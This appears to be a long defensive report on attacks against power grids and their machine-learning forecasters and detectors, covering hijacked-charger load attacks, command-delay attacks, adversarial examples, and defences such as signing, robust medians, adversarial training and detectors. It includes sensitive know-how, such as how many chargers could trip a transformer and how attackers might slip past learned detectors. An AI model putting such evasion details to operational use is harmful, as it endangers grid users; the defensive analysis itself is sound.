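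A home car charger in Germany typically draws 11 kW, so adding 4,500 MW of demand would take about 410,000 chargers. The attacker would need to control many more, because a charger can add demand only if a car is plugged in and not already charging. If a quarter of chargers met that condition, the attacker would need about 1.6 million. Criminals have hijacked devices on a comparable scale. The Mirai botnet had up to 600,000 devices, though most were cameras and routers, which use little power.

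A local outage takes far fewer chargers. Goerke and colleagues consider a typical transformer that supplies 110–230 German households. Its fuses trip within a few minutes at a load of about 1,008 kW. Even at the quietest time, the households already draw about 39 kW, so an attacker would need to add 969 kW, the load of about 88 chargers. In another study they cite, 68 electric cars caused a local blackout in a simulated network of 170 households.

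Researchers disagree about whether such attacks could black out a whole country. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated hijacked high-power appliances and found that attackers could use them to raise the grid's operating costs, cause local outages and, at worst, cause large blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that this analysis left out grids' existing protections against sudden faults. When they included those protections in a simulation of a large North American grid, the damage was much more limited.

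Load shedding, one of these protections, also weakens the attack, because disconnecting a neighbourhood disconnects any hijacked appliances there. But the customers in that neighbourhood still lose power, so an attacker who would be satisfied with a partial blackout still succeeds.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari and colleagues, 2022) challenged the reassuring conclusion. An attacker who knows the grid's layout and current state can choose which appliances to switch and when, and so do more harm than one who switches them blindly. Zografopoulos and colleagues are also concerned about attackers who keep adjusting demand in response to the frequency. Such attacks are most dangerous when few large spinning generators are running, because their momentum normally slows changes in frequency.

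Route Fifty reported in 2019 that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered the likelihood of load-altering attacks low but possibly rising.

German researchers have since found a way to cause a similar disturbance without hijacking any appliance. Grid operators in Germany can send encrypted commands to household devices through smart meter gateways. In *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker on the network between operator and device. This attacker can't read or change a command but can delay it, by up to 48 hours in some configurations. An order to reduce solar output at noon on Monday could take effect on Tuesday, when the grid needs the power.

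Stoll and colleagues confirmed the delays in a laboratory, then estimated that delaying commands to several hundred thousand devices at once could change the grid's frequency enough to lead to load shedding. They are cautious about extrapolating from one device to so many, because the attacker has to recognise the right messages from their size and timing, which differ between products. It is uncertain how much knowledge of one product would help with the next.

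### How much access do laboratory attackers get?

Attackers in load-altering studies control huge numbers of appliances, and those in studies of adversarial examples often know everything about the model. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) surveys 34 papers on attacks against learned models in power grids. Twenty included a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, and ten of those tested no other kind. Sánchez and colleagues call white-box access an extreme worst case, often linked to insiders, and consider partial knowledge more common in practice.

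An attacker who uses a surrogate model still needs training data similar to the target's. Attacks can also depend on other conditions that are just as hard to meet, such as the damage to power lines in the attack by Ren and colleagues.

Independent checks are rare too. Only four of the 34 papers supplied code for their attacks. Three of those four left out files or modules, and the fourth paper's code produced results consistent with the paper's claims.

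Still, the Polish case suggests that a patient intruder can learn a great deal. After months of activity inside the large heat plant's network, the attackers downloaded emails and documents about control systems from cloud services. They were looking for ways to reach and damage equipment, and CERT Polska doesn't mention any theft of a forecasting model or its training data. But a government's hackers could plausibly get enough information for a grey-box attack. They seem unlikely to gain full knowledge of the model without an insider or a break-in at the company that built it.

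### Is an adversarial example worth the trouble?

| Method | What the attacker needs | Direct effect | Would the operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy controllers, as in Poland | Administrator access at each site | Loss of monitoring and remote control | Immediately |
| Command equipment, as in Ukraine | Access to control systems | Power cuts | Immediately |
| Switch appliances together | About 90 chargers for one transformer, hundreds of thousands or more for the European grid | Overload or a change in frequency | Immediately, but perhaps not the cause |
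| Delay genuine commands | A position on the network path and knowledge of the traffic | Devices act at the wrong time | Probably, if many devices are involved |
| Adversarial example | Control of some inputs and a good surrogate model | A wrong forecast or a missed alarm | Perhaps never |

An attacker who wants a blackout mostly doesn't need adversarial examples. Opening a breaker works at once, while a false forecast has no effect until an operator acts on it, and the operator may correct the plan when actual demand starts to differ from the forecast. An attacker with enough access to falsify a plant's readings can often send it commands too. Changes small enough to stay hidden may also achieve little. Kortmann and Cramer found that flexible factories subjected to such changes kept more than 90% of their savings.

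This argument is weaker for attackers who can change data but can't send commands to grid equipment. Someone inside a weather company's systems can't open a breaker, so altering the forecast is one of the few ways they could affect a grid.

It also assumes that the attacker wants a blackout. The Polish attacks caused one morning of disruption, after which companies investigated and governments publicly blamed Russia. A small falsification can continue for months, and if someone discovers it, the attacker can plausibly blame a faulty sensor. On a grid with 8,000 MW of demand, the 0.5% shift that would need 144 days to stand out amounts to 40 MW, or 960 MWh a day. If electricity bought at short notice costs €20 more per MWh, correcting the error costs about €19,000 a day and €2.8 million over the whole period. That is a minor expense for a national grid, but a trader who knew about the error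 in advance could make good money from it.

Adversarial examples could also make a cruder attack easier. In the first grid simulation by Chen, Tan and Zhang, the operator kept about 240 MW in reserve. An attacker would need to hijack roughly 22,000 chargers of 11 kW each to use up that reserve, but only about 3,600 if a falsified forecast had already left the grid 200 MW short. A real operator might notice the shortfall during the day and start another generator, so the attacker would have to strike before then.

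Breaking in doesn't always take much skill. Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws, but equipment in the field often waits years for an update. In the Polish case, the attackers got a long way with default passwords.

Easy access favours crude attacks first, because they require nothing more once the attacker is inside. An adversarial example also requires data, a surrogate model and some understanding of how the operator uses the forecast. AI can probably reduce that work. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote most of the file-wiping script used against the Polish manufacturing company. The script was not very good, because a shortcut apparently meant to speed it up slowed it down considerably.

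## How can operators stop false data before it reaches a model?

To feed a model false data, an attacker has to get into a device, a network or a company's account, and then change a reading without anyone rejecting it. Operators can make the first step harder with access controls, which are ordinary computer security and help whether or not a learned model uses the data. They can also check the readings themselves to catch false data from attackers who get in anyway.

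### Passwords and vendor accounts

At some of the wind and solar sites hit in the Polish attacks, the computers that display the substation's status still had the default password from installation, and the attackers logged in and wiped them. Where the administrator account had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it and failed, and those computers survived, according to CERT Polska. After the attacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged operators to change default passwords immediately and to make their installers and suppliers do the same, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports.

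Changing a default password doesn't always keep attackers out. Attackers reached the smaller heat plant through a cellular router that no longer had its default password, and CERT Polska could not establish how they got in. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, protects against a stolen password. Neither measure helps if a flaw lets someone bypass the login, and Swiss testers found such flaws in almost all the inverters they examined.

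Operators can also limit what a stolen login can control. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand from the total of 1,000 equal-sized sites, and one vendor account can change the settings at all of them. Someone who steals that account and makes every site misreport by 10% changes the total by 10%. If the vendor instead has 20 accounts, each controlling a different 50 sites, someone who steals one account and does the same changes the total by only 0.5%.

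This works only if the 20 accounts have different passwords and no administrator account overrides them all. Many vendor accounts also have more permissions than they need. A technician who only looks up fault codes doesn't need to be able to change settings or install software.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also covers vendors. CISA wrote it with eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance suggests that operators ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. It also recommends contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and restrict what the vendor does with the operator's data.

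### Separating networks

Many of the Polish wind and solar sites had divided their networks into segments to keep an intruder in one from reaching the others. But the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the division. They probably used those rights to obtain an account with access to every segment.

The attackers reached the smaller heat plant through a wind farm. The wind farm had the required serial link, but nobody had set requirements for its cellular router's administration page, which the attackers could reach through the firewall. CERT Polska now advises companies to stop devices on a private cellular network from contacting one another and to allow only connections on an approved list. A company that can't check how the network is configured should trust it no more than it trusts the internet.

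A similar idea underlies "zero trust", in which every user and device must prove its identity and permissions wherever it is on the network. In April, CISA (2026) and four other US government bodies published a guide on applying zero trust to operational technology.

For learned models, the nine agencies prefer one-way transfer, in which the control network sends data out to the model and accepts no connection back. An intruder who takes over the model's computer then can't use it to enter the plant. One-way transfer doesn't stop false data from reaching the model, though, because the link carries false readings as well as true ones.

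### What a signed message proves

To sign a message, a device combines it with a secret key to produce a short code. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a digit of the message since the device signed it, the check fails. Someone on the network between a solar farm and the control centre therefore can't change a signed report from 80 MW to 70 MW without being detected.

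Attackers could still replay an old report, because yesterday's reading of 70 MW also has a valid signature. The signed part of the message needs a time stamp or a serial number so the receiver can reject anything old or repeated. A time stamp can also expose a delayed message, provided the clocks at both ends are right.

A signature proves which device's key signed a reading, but not that the reading is true. An intruder who controls an inverter can change a reading from 80 MW to 70 MW before the inverter signs it. Someone can also distort a reading without touching the software, by shading a light sensor or warming a thermometer.

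The same limit applies further along the path. If an aggregator adds up 1,000 meter readings and signs the total, the grid operator knows only that the total came from the aggregator. To check the individual meters' signatures, the operator would also need the original readings.

Operators can sign messages without encrypting them, which leaves the messages readable. CISA recommends signing messages broadly and encrypting sensitive data such as passwords. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, which summarises interviews that CISA conducted in five sectors, reports that many operators assume secure communication means encrypting everything. They worry that encryption would stop them from monitoring their own traffic and finding faults.

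Signing sensor readings does not stop an eavesdropper from using them to train a surrogate model, so the inputs to important models are worth encrypting too.

### The right device, running the right software

If a device keeps its secret key in ordinary memory, an intruder may be able to copy it and impersonate the device from anywhere. Hardware-based identity prevents this by keeping the key in a chip designed never to release it, or by deriving the identity from the device's physical properties. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a method that identifies a distributed energy resource by the characteristics of its battery. An attacker must then take over the real device, which may still be possible remotely.

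An intruder can also take over a device by replacing its firmware, the built-in software. Many devices can check the manufacturer's signature on new firmware before they install it. Newer versions of the controller at most of the Polish sites had this feature, but owners had to turn it on, and CERT Polska found that none had. Turning it on might not have been enough, because a flaw let attackers bypass the check until the manufacturer fixed it in a later version.

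Some researchers add hardware that monitors how a device's processor behaves, instead of relying on the software to verify itself. But a manufacturer whose systems have been compromised could still sign harmful firmware, and an intruder could still alter readings by changing a calibration setting, without installing new firmware.

Zografopoulos and colleagues conclude that operators can't assume devices at the edge of the grid are trustworthy, because the devices have many owners and consumer equipment has weak protection. Security has to work even when attackers control some of the devices.

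### Comparing a reading with something else

An operator can check a site's output against its neighbours' output, the weather or a digital twin, which is a running simulation of the equipment. The US Department of Energy is funding a project to develop digital twins for solar power. According to pv magazine, the researchers compare an inverter's behaviour with its twin's to find abnormal power settings.

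Suppose a solar farm is producing 80 MW in sunlight of 800 watts per square metre (W/m²), and an attacker makes it report 72 MW. A twin that receives the correct sunlight reading predicts 80 MW, so the false report doesn't match. But if the attacker also lowers the sunlight reading by 10%, to 720 W/m², the twin predicts about 72 MW and the false report matches. Comparing the report with data from a neighbouring farm could still expose it, unless the same break-in gives the attacker access to that data too.

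Zografopoulos and colleagues name three main problems with digital twins: making them accurate enough, keeping them synchronized with the real equipment, and protecting them, since they are valuable targets. If a twin's predictions are normally off by 3%, it can't reliably detect a single reading that is 1% wrong.

Comparing a solar farm with its neighbours has a similar limit, because clouds pass over one farm before another. Suppose the outputs of two 100 MW farms typically differ by 5 MW at any moment, but by only 1 MW averaged over a day. An alarm set at three times the typical difference would miss a 10 MW falsification that lasted a few minutes but catch one that lasted all day. An attacker who needs only one bad forecast is therefore harder to catch than one who wants to shift forecasts for months.

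Operators need to check weather forecasts separately, for example by comparing those from two suppliers. If the suppliers' temperature forecasts usually agree to within 1 °C, the operator could catch many of the 2.2 °C changes that Chen, Tan and Zhang made to the Swiss data. The operator would probably miss their smallest changes, of about 0.6 °C, which could still shift the model's forecast considerably.

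The operator also has to decide what the model should use when a reading fails a check. Operators often use an older value or an estimate from neighbouring sites. An attacker who knows this might send obviously false data to force the model to rely on the less accurate substitute. The nine agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors.

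They also recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs with time stamps, which would help an investigator recognise an adversarial example. The log should be on a separate system, since intruders may erase logs, as they did in Poland. CERT Polska recommends collecting logs centrally for the devices that connect a plant to a private cellular network.

### Averages that resist a false reading

When several sensors measure the same thing, the operator can limit the influence of any one sensor by using the median, which is the middle reading, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest.

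Suppose five light sensors at a solar farm read 790, 795, 800, 805 and 810 W/m². The table shows what happens when an attacker changes some of them:

| Change to the readings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| One large change: 810 becomes 300 | 698 | 795 | 795 |
| Two: 805 and 810 become 300 | 597 | 628 | 790 |
| Three: 800, 805 and 810 become 300 | 497 | 463 | 300 |
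| One small change: 800 becomes 808 | 801.6 | 802.7 | 805 |

One wildly false reading moves the mean by 102 W/m² and the median by only 5. With two false readings, the median is still close to the truth, but the trimmed mean isn't, because it discards only one of them. If three of the five readings are false, the attacker can set the median to any value, and a check that flags sensors far from the median would report the two genuine ones as faulty.

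The last row matters most for adversarial examples. A 1% change to a single sensor moves the median about three times as far as the mean. As with the three thermometers, the attacker can still choose where the median falls between genuine readings. If the attacker repeated a shift of 5 W/m², or 0.6%, in the right direction at each step, a model that magnified errors as much as the 24-reading forecaster could turn it into an error of nearly 4%.

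Sensors that agree closely reduce this effect. Operators also need to count each supplier once, however many sensors it has. Suppose the three sensors that falsely read 300 share one company's cloud, and the other two use separate suppliers. If the operator first takes the median for each supplier, the results are 300, 790 and 795. The median of those is 790, 10 below the true figure.

### Why operators don't already do this

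Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, as CISA noted in guidance covered by MeriTalk. Many operators still use the old versions, which let an intruder impersonate a device or alter a message in transit.

Cost is a major barrier to secure communication. According to Help Net Security, operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support it can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus licence fees. Replacing long-lived equipment early is also expensive. Operators often preferred to spend the money on separating and monitoring networks, because those costs were easier to predict and justify.

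Operators also worried that signing would disrupt the grid by slowing messages down on weak processors, since some messages that trigger protective equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds. This is a poor reason to leave a forecaster's inputs unsigned, because they are far less urgent. Zografopoulos and colleagues also cite research showing that signatures designed to resist quantum computers can meet the time limits even for the fast messages.

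Expired certificates are a more realistic worry. A certificate links a public key to a device and has to be renewed. Operators feared that if someone forgot to renew one, their systems would drop critical safety messages, and some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. Joint guidance for buyers, published through IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends products that raise an obvious alarm when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue.

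Responsibility for certificates is often unclear within a company, because one team manages the field devices, another manages the certificates, and neither may be responsible for the whole process. Incentives are even weaker between separate parties. A household would have to pay more for a secure inverter, but the grid operator gets most of the benefit of an accurate solar forecast. Size thresholds, such as 25 MW in Denmark and 75 MW in US standards, exempt the sites whose owners are least likely to pay for security voluntarily.

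A gateway is a cheaper option for old equipment. It sits in front of the devices and signs their messages before they cross a wider network. Messages between the devices and the gateway remain unprotected, so an intruder inside the site can still alter them. CISA recommends introducing secure communication in phases, giving priority to remote access and firmware updates. Operators of learned models could also prioritize the data feeds that most influence their forecasts.

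### What the rules require

**IEC 62443** is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Under these standards, operators divide a system into zones by risk and control the connections between them. Control systems must also check the syntax and content of inputs that directly affect control. This check should catch impossible values, but probably not plausible false ones. Companies follow the series voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

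**IEEE 1547.3** is a guide to cybersecurity for distributed energy resources such as rooftop solar panels and batteries. IEEE (2023) published the current version in December 2023. Its recommendations are not requirements, and users decide which ones suit their systems. The guide covers the connection between these resources and the grid, but not the models that later process their data.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, is binding through national laws. It requires companies in sectors such as energy to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and to use encryption and multi-factor login where appropriate. It has no specific rules for the inputs to machine-learning models, although an operator could reasonably treat a purchased weather feed as a supplier risk. It doesn't cover households or, with some exceptions, companies with fewer than 50 employees and an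 annual turnover of no more than €10 million.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 26 requires companies that use a high-risk system to ensure that its input data is relevant and representative to the extent that they control it, but a grid operator has little control over a weather forecast it buys.

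These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms.

Many grid models may never be subject to the Act's rules for high-risk AI. In electricity supply, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component", which the European Commission explains is because its failure could endanger lives and disrupt society. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines define this category narrowly, requiring a system to meet several conditions at once.

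The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a safety function to be part of the purpose the provider intends for the system. It excludes systems meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A demand forecaster sold to cut costs would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power. A stability model sold to prevent dangerous failures would be more likely to fall under them. Attack detectors would probably fall outside the rules, because a recital in the original Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

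**The joint guidance from December 2025** applies to a wider range of models. It tells operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, find out how vendors access their data, and test AI systems away from live equipment first. But the guidance is voluntary, and CISA and its partners warn that current international technical standards for AI were mostly designed for office and business computing rather than industrial equipment.

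## How can the model be made harder to mislead, and how should that be tested?

Some false readings will get past access controls and data checks, so it also matters how strongly the model responds to them. Researchers have tried training models on attacked data, averaging over random noise, repairing suspicious inputs, and changing the system under attack so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They have tested most of these defences only against attackers who didn't know about them.

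### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, θ, that minimise a model's average loss on past data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done their worst to every example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i ]

The inner maximization finds the attack that most increases the model's error, and the outer minimization trains the model to reduce that error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so engineers approximate it by running a gradient attack at each training step, then train the model to give the correct answer on the altered data.

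A linear forecaster does have an exact solution. If L is the absolute error, the worst case is the ordinary error plus ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Suppose each reading can change by 1 MW, and compare the 24-reading forecaster with one that simply averages the 24 readings (the clean errors are invented):

| Forecaster | Sum of the weights' sizes | Average error, clean data | Average error, worst case |
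|---|---|---|---|
| 24-reading forecaster | 6 | 2 MW | 8 MW |
| Simple average | 1 | 4 MW | 5 MW |

Ordinary training would produce the 24-reading forecaster, while adversarial training would produce the simple average. The average relies less on any particular pattern in the readings, so it is less accurate on clean data.

Adversarial training made the German wind model of Heinrich and colleagues far more robust, but raised its error on clean data from 5.2% to 6.2% of capacity. An early study, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, found that adversarial training and model hardening cut forecast error by 72% on electricity data. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack had raised the error. If an attack had multiplied the error by ten, a 72% cut would still leave it 2.8 times as large as before the attack.

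Li and colleagues applied adversarial training to a network that detects false data in a simulated 118-bus grid. The attacker knew the network completely and had to keep the readings consistent with the linear physical check. The table shows the share of attacks that the detector caught:

| Readings the attacker controls, out of 186 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1–4% | 6–15% |
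| 80 | 11–19% | 43–47% |
| 85 | 4–7% | 61–64% |
| 90 | 4–13% | 62–69% |

Overall accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, so the detector made about three times as many errors. Training took about 650 seconds instead of 10, largely because every practice attack also had to pass the physical check.

The test also showed a mismatch between the defence and the threat, because an attacker hiding a false data injection does not need to keep the extra change small, as long as the total obeys the physical laws. Some of the attacks that evaded the retrained detector used changes more than ten times as large as before.

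Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, replaced ε with a more realistic limit: the attacker may make any change that doesn't trigger the operator's detector. Their forecaster predicts one customer's electricity consumption 12 hours ahead. They compared two detectors with an ordinary limit on the size of the change:

| Limit on the attacker | Error, clean data | Size of the attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
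|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 4–5 false alarms a month | 46.4 | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary size limit | 46.4 | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |
| Check on forecast errors, 2–3 false alarms a year | 46.2 | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |

Anand and Pappas favour the autoencoder because the error per unit of attack was about 10% lower than with the ordinary limit. But the attack could grow so large with the autoencoder that the total error was the highest of the three methods. An operator should care more about total error, which was lowest with the check on forecast errors. That check also produced far fewer false alarms.

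The error on clean data was 48.2 before adversarial training, so here the defence slightly improved accuracy on clean data. Anand and Pappas attribute this to less overfitting. On road-traffic data, the same method lowered the error under attack by about 5% but raised the error on clean data by about 6%, which is a poor trade-off unless attacks are common.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and combines the answers. Its appeal is a mathematical guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published for classifiers in 2019. Suppose the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of σ, and a yes-or-no classifier gives the same answer on a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. No change shorter than

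R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then reverse the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the readings.

If a detector raises an alarm on 90% of the noisy copies and σ is 1 MW, R is 1.28 MW. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over 24 readings, the guarantee covers only 0.26 MW on each. To cover 1 MW on each reading, σ would have to be about 3.8 MW, and the detector would still have to recognise attacks through that much noise.

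For a forecaster, a similar guarantee applies to the median of the noisy forecasts. If the attacker's change has a length of σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the genuine input. This guarantee doesn't necessarily make the forecaster harder to mislead. For example, changing all 24 readings by 1 MW is a change of length 4.9 MW. With σ at 4.9 MW, the guarantee for the 24-reading forecaster allows a shift of up to 6 MW, exactly as much as the attack achieves without smoothing. Averaging over noise doesn't protect a linear model, but it helps a model that overreacts to particular patterns, because the noise blurs them.

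The guarantee also ensures only that the forecast stays near the one the genuine data would have produced, not that it is right. It is poorly suited to time series. If a solar farm's output is rising by 20 MW an hour, reporting it 15 minutes late changes each reading by 5 MW. Over 12 readings, the change has a Euclidean length of 17 MW, far outside any practical limit. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that these guarantees may not cover the attacks that matter for energy data. A slow drift could stay within the limit every day and still distort the data used for retraining.

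Smoothing usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and evaluating 1,000 noisy copies requires running the model 1,000 times. Those runs may be trivial for a small network but expensive with a commercial forecaster that charges for each query.

### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

Utilities can't retrain a commercial forecaster that they can use only through its supplier's interface. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a detector that leaves the forecaster unchanged. It relies on large pretrained forecasters' ability to accept inputs of different lengths.

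In the simplest version, the detector splits 480 hourly readings into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. The forecaster makes a prediction from each half, and the detector calculates the correlation between the two predictions. Genuine data has much the same pattern in both halves, so the predictions usually agree. An attacker normally tunes the changes to the full sequence, and they affect the two halves differently. The detector rejects the input if the correlation falls below a threshold set on clean data (0.915 in one test).

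Across three forecasters and three energy datasets, the detector missed 0–8.7% of attacks and rejected 0–7.2% of clean inputs. It caught at least 99% of white-box attacks on one forecaster. About 30% of the attacks it missed did no damage to the forecast.

These results are good, but false alarms are a problem. In the worst case, Ma and colleagues set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and got 7.2%, or five of 69 clean inputs. The test sets are small, so this could be partly chance. Even at 3.9%, the rate in several of their tests, an hourly forecaster would produce almost one false alarm a day. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 40 would be real.

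An attacker who knows about the detector is a more serious threat. Ma and colleagues argue that the operator can choose at random how to split the input and which of the resulting forecasts to compare. Four shortened inputs give six pairs of forecasts, and there are 63 ways to choose one or more of those pairs. But an attack that makes all six pairs agree closely would probably pass whichever pairs the operator chose. The researchers tested an attack that altered only 40% of the readings, and the detector caught it 99% of the time. They did not test one that tries to give every shortened input the same wrong forecast.

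Correlation can also miss an attack. If an attack raises both forecasts by 300 MW in every hour, their correlation doesn't change. Ma and colleagues also tried measuring the distance between the forecasts, but that can't reveal a shared error either.

### Repairing a rejected input

Rejecting an input leaves the operator without a forecast, so the system that Shi and colleagues designed repairs the inputs it rejects. Six models each score the input using different evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster would have predicted the latest readings from the earlier ones. A seventh model combines the scores and accepts or rejects the input.

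The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three datasets and against both attacks. Other versions fell to about 0.78 in some tests, while the anomaly detector built into a commercial forecaster never exceeded 0.32. The elaborate method for combining the scores seems to matter less than the evidence being combined. In a separate comparison, that method scored 0.965, while logistic regression, which is much simpler, scored 0.920.

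To repair the readings, the system uses a wavelet transform to separate them into a slow trend and four levels of faster detail. It finds a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer, uses it to decide how much of the fast detail to remove, and reassembles the series. If it finds no close match, it skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes demand will stay as it was.

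Repair cut the squared error in the inputs by 35–83%, but the remaining error was still large. Shi and colleagues scale this error so that replacing every reading with the true average would score 1, and all their repaired inputs scored more than 1.5 on average. A few nearly constant series can inflate this measure, but the scores suggest that the repaired data often matched the true readings poorly. Forecast error, measured against forecasts from clean data, fell by 39–89% with one forecaster and by 9–45% with the other.

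Repair also worked least well when operators would need it most:

| Conditions | Cut in input error | Rejected inputs it could repair | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, same season as the clean data | 62% | 94% | 2% |
| Different season | 43% | 73% | 8% |
| Rare events | 29% | 55% | 10% |

Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit from an IEEE standard for substation messages. The worst case would leave only 1.5 milliseconds to deliver the message, though the limit hardly matters for an hourly demand forecast.

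Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, but neither of the two attacks they ran was designed to evade it. The repair step removes rapid fluctuations from the readings. An attacker who raises every reading by 1% adds almost no rapid fluctuation, so the repair would leave the error in place.

### A pretrained forecaster as a second detector

Forecasting models can also check the measurements themselves. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) uses TimesFM, a forecaster that Google trained on many kinds of time series, to predict each sensor's next reading from its past ones. The detector raises an alarm if the combined prediction errors exceed a threshold. It needs only a short stretch of clean data to set that threshold, with no grid model or further training.

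The simulated grid had 14 buses and 34 measurements, and its conventional detector already used the grid's equations. False data designed to pass that detector raised no alarm there, but the TimesFM detector caught the attack in all ten trials. The TimesFM detector also kept raising alarms throughout a replay attack, which the conventional detector flagged only at the beginning.

The two detectors complement each other because the conventional one checks whether the readings agree with one another under the laws of physics, while TimesFM checks whether each sensor's readings fit that sensor's own past. A false injection that starts suddenly may pass the first check but fail the second, though TimesFM would probably be less likely to detect one that builds up slowly.

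In those tests the attacker did not know about the second detector. Anand and colleagues let an attacker query it only in a much simpler system, a weight on a spring with one sensor. There, having to evade both detectors reduced the error the attacker could cause from 0.637 to 0.007. This result is encouraging, but it comes from ten trials in which the attacker had only 20 rounds of search to improve the attack.

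### Keeping the target moving

Zografopoulos and colleagues list moving target defence among the main ways to mitigate attacks on grids. This defence keeps changing the system that the attacker has studied. One version changes the electrical properties of power lines, using devices that some grids already use to steer power flows.

Suppose two parallel lines carry equal power, and an attacker hides a false increase by adding the same amount to both meter readings. The operator then adjusts one line so that it carries 10% less than the other. If the attacker doesn't notice and still adds equal amounts, the readings no longer fit the expected 10% difference. With a typical meter error of 1 MW and a false-alarm rate of 1%, adding 50 MW to each reading would cause an alarm 87% of the time, while adding 5 MW would cause one only 1.5% of the time. The defence therefore works much better against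 large injections than against the small changes in an adversarial example.

It also costs money, because operators normally set these devices to reduce losses and relieve crowded lines, and any other setting tends to make electricity more expensive. If a grid spends €100,000 an hour on generation and the changes raise that cost by 0.5%, the defence costs about €4.4 million a year. Frequent changes add wear and planning work, but infrequent ones give an intruder time to work out the new settings from the readings.

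An operator can instead switch at random between several models. The benefit depends on how differently they respond to the same attack. In Mode and Hoque's tests, attacks prepared on one network kept 51–83% of their effect on another. If an operator switched at random between three such networks, an attack prepared on one would still do 67–89% of its full damage on average. Three similar networks therefore add little protection, and the operator has to maintain them all.

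Li and colleagues proposed a way to add randomness with less computation, by inserting zeros at random positions among the readings before they enter a detector. This greatly weakened their attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. But an attacker who knows about the zeros could search for changes to the readings that work on average across the zeros' possible positions.

In the doctoral dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids: Explainability as a Double-Edged Sword*, Sánchez Collado (2026) found that a light form of moving target defence made learned intrusion detectors considerably more robust without much extra computing. The defence made the detectors rely more evenly on their inputs and removed fragile correlations. The dissertation also shows that software that explains a model's decisions can help attackers, because it reveals which inputs matter most. Regulators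 encourage such explanations, so operators should restrict who can see them.

### Limiting the harm from a wrong forecast

Operators can also keep a simple fallback, such as a persistence forecast, in case the model is wrong. The fallback is harder to mislead because it doesn't magnify errors, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary days.

Another option is to limit how far the learned forecast can depart from a simple one. Suppose the simple forecast is 8,000 MW and the limit is 200 MW either way:

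| Situation | Actual demand | Learned forecast | Forecast after the limit | Shortfall without the limit | Shortfall with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8,050 MW | 8,050 MW | 8,050 MW | None | None |
| Ordinary day, attack | 8,050 MW | 7,000 MW | 7,800 MW | 1,050 MW | 250 MW |
| Heatwave, no attack | 8,700 MW | 8,650 MW | 8,200 MW | 50 MW | 500 MW |

The limit removes three-quarters of the harm from the attack but causes a serious shortfall in the heatwave, when the learned model was right. It might be better to call an operator about a large disagreement than to correct it automatically.

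Shi and colleagues designed a system in which a language model reads device logs at a virtual power plant and reports suspected attacks, but only a person can act on the reports. In a simulated month, the model caught 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts. It caught only two of the four attacks in which an intruder manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre, so requiring human approval does more to prevent rash action than missed attacks.

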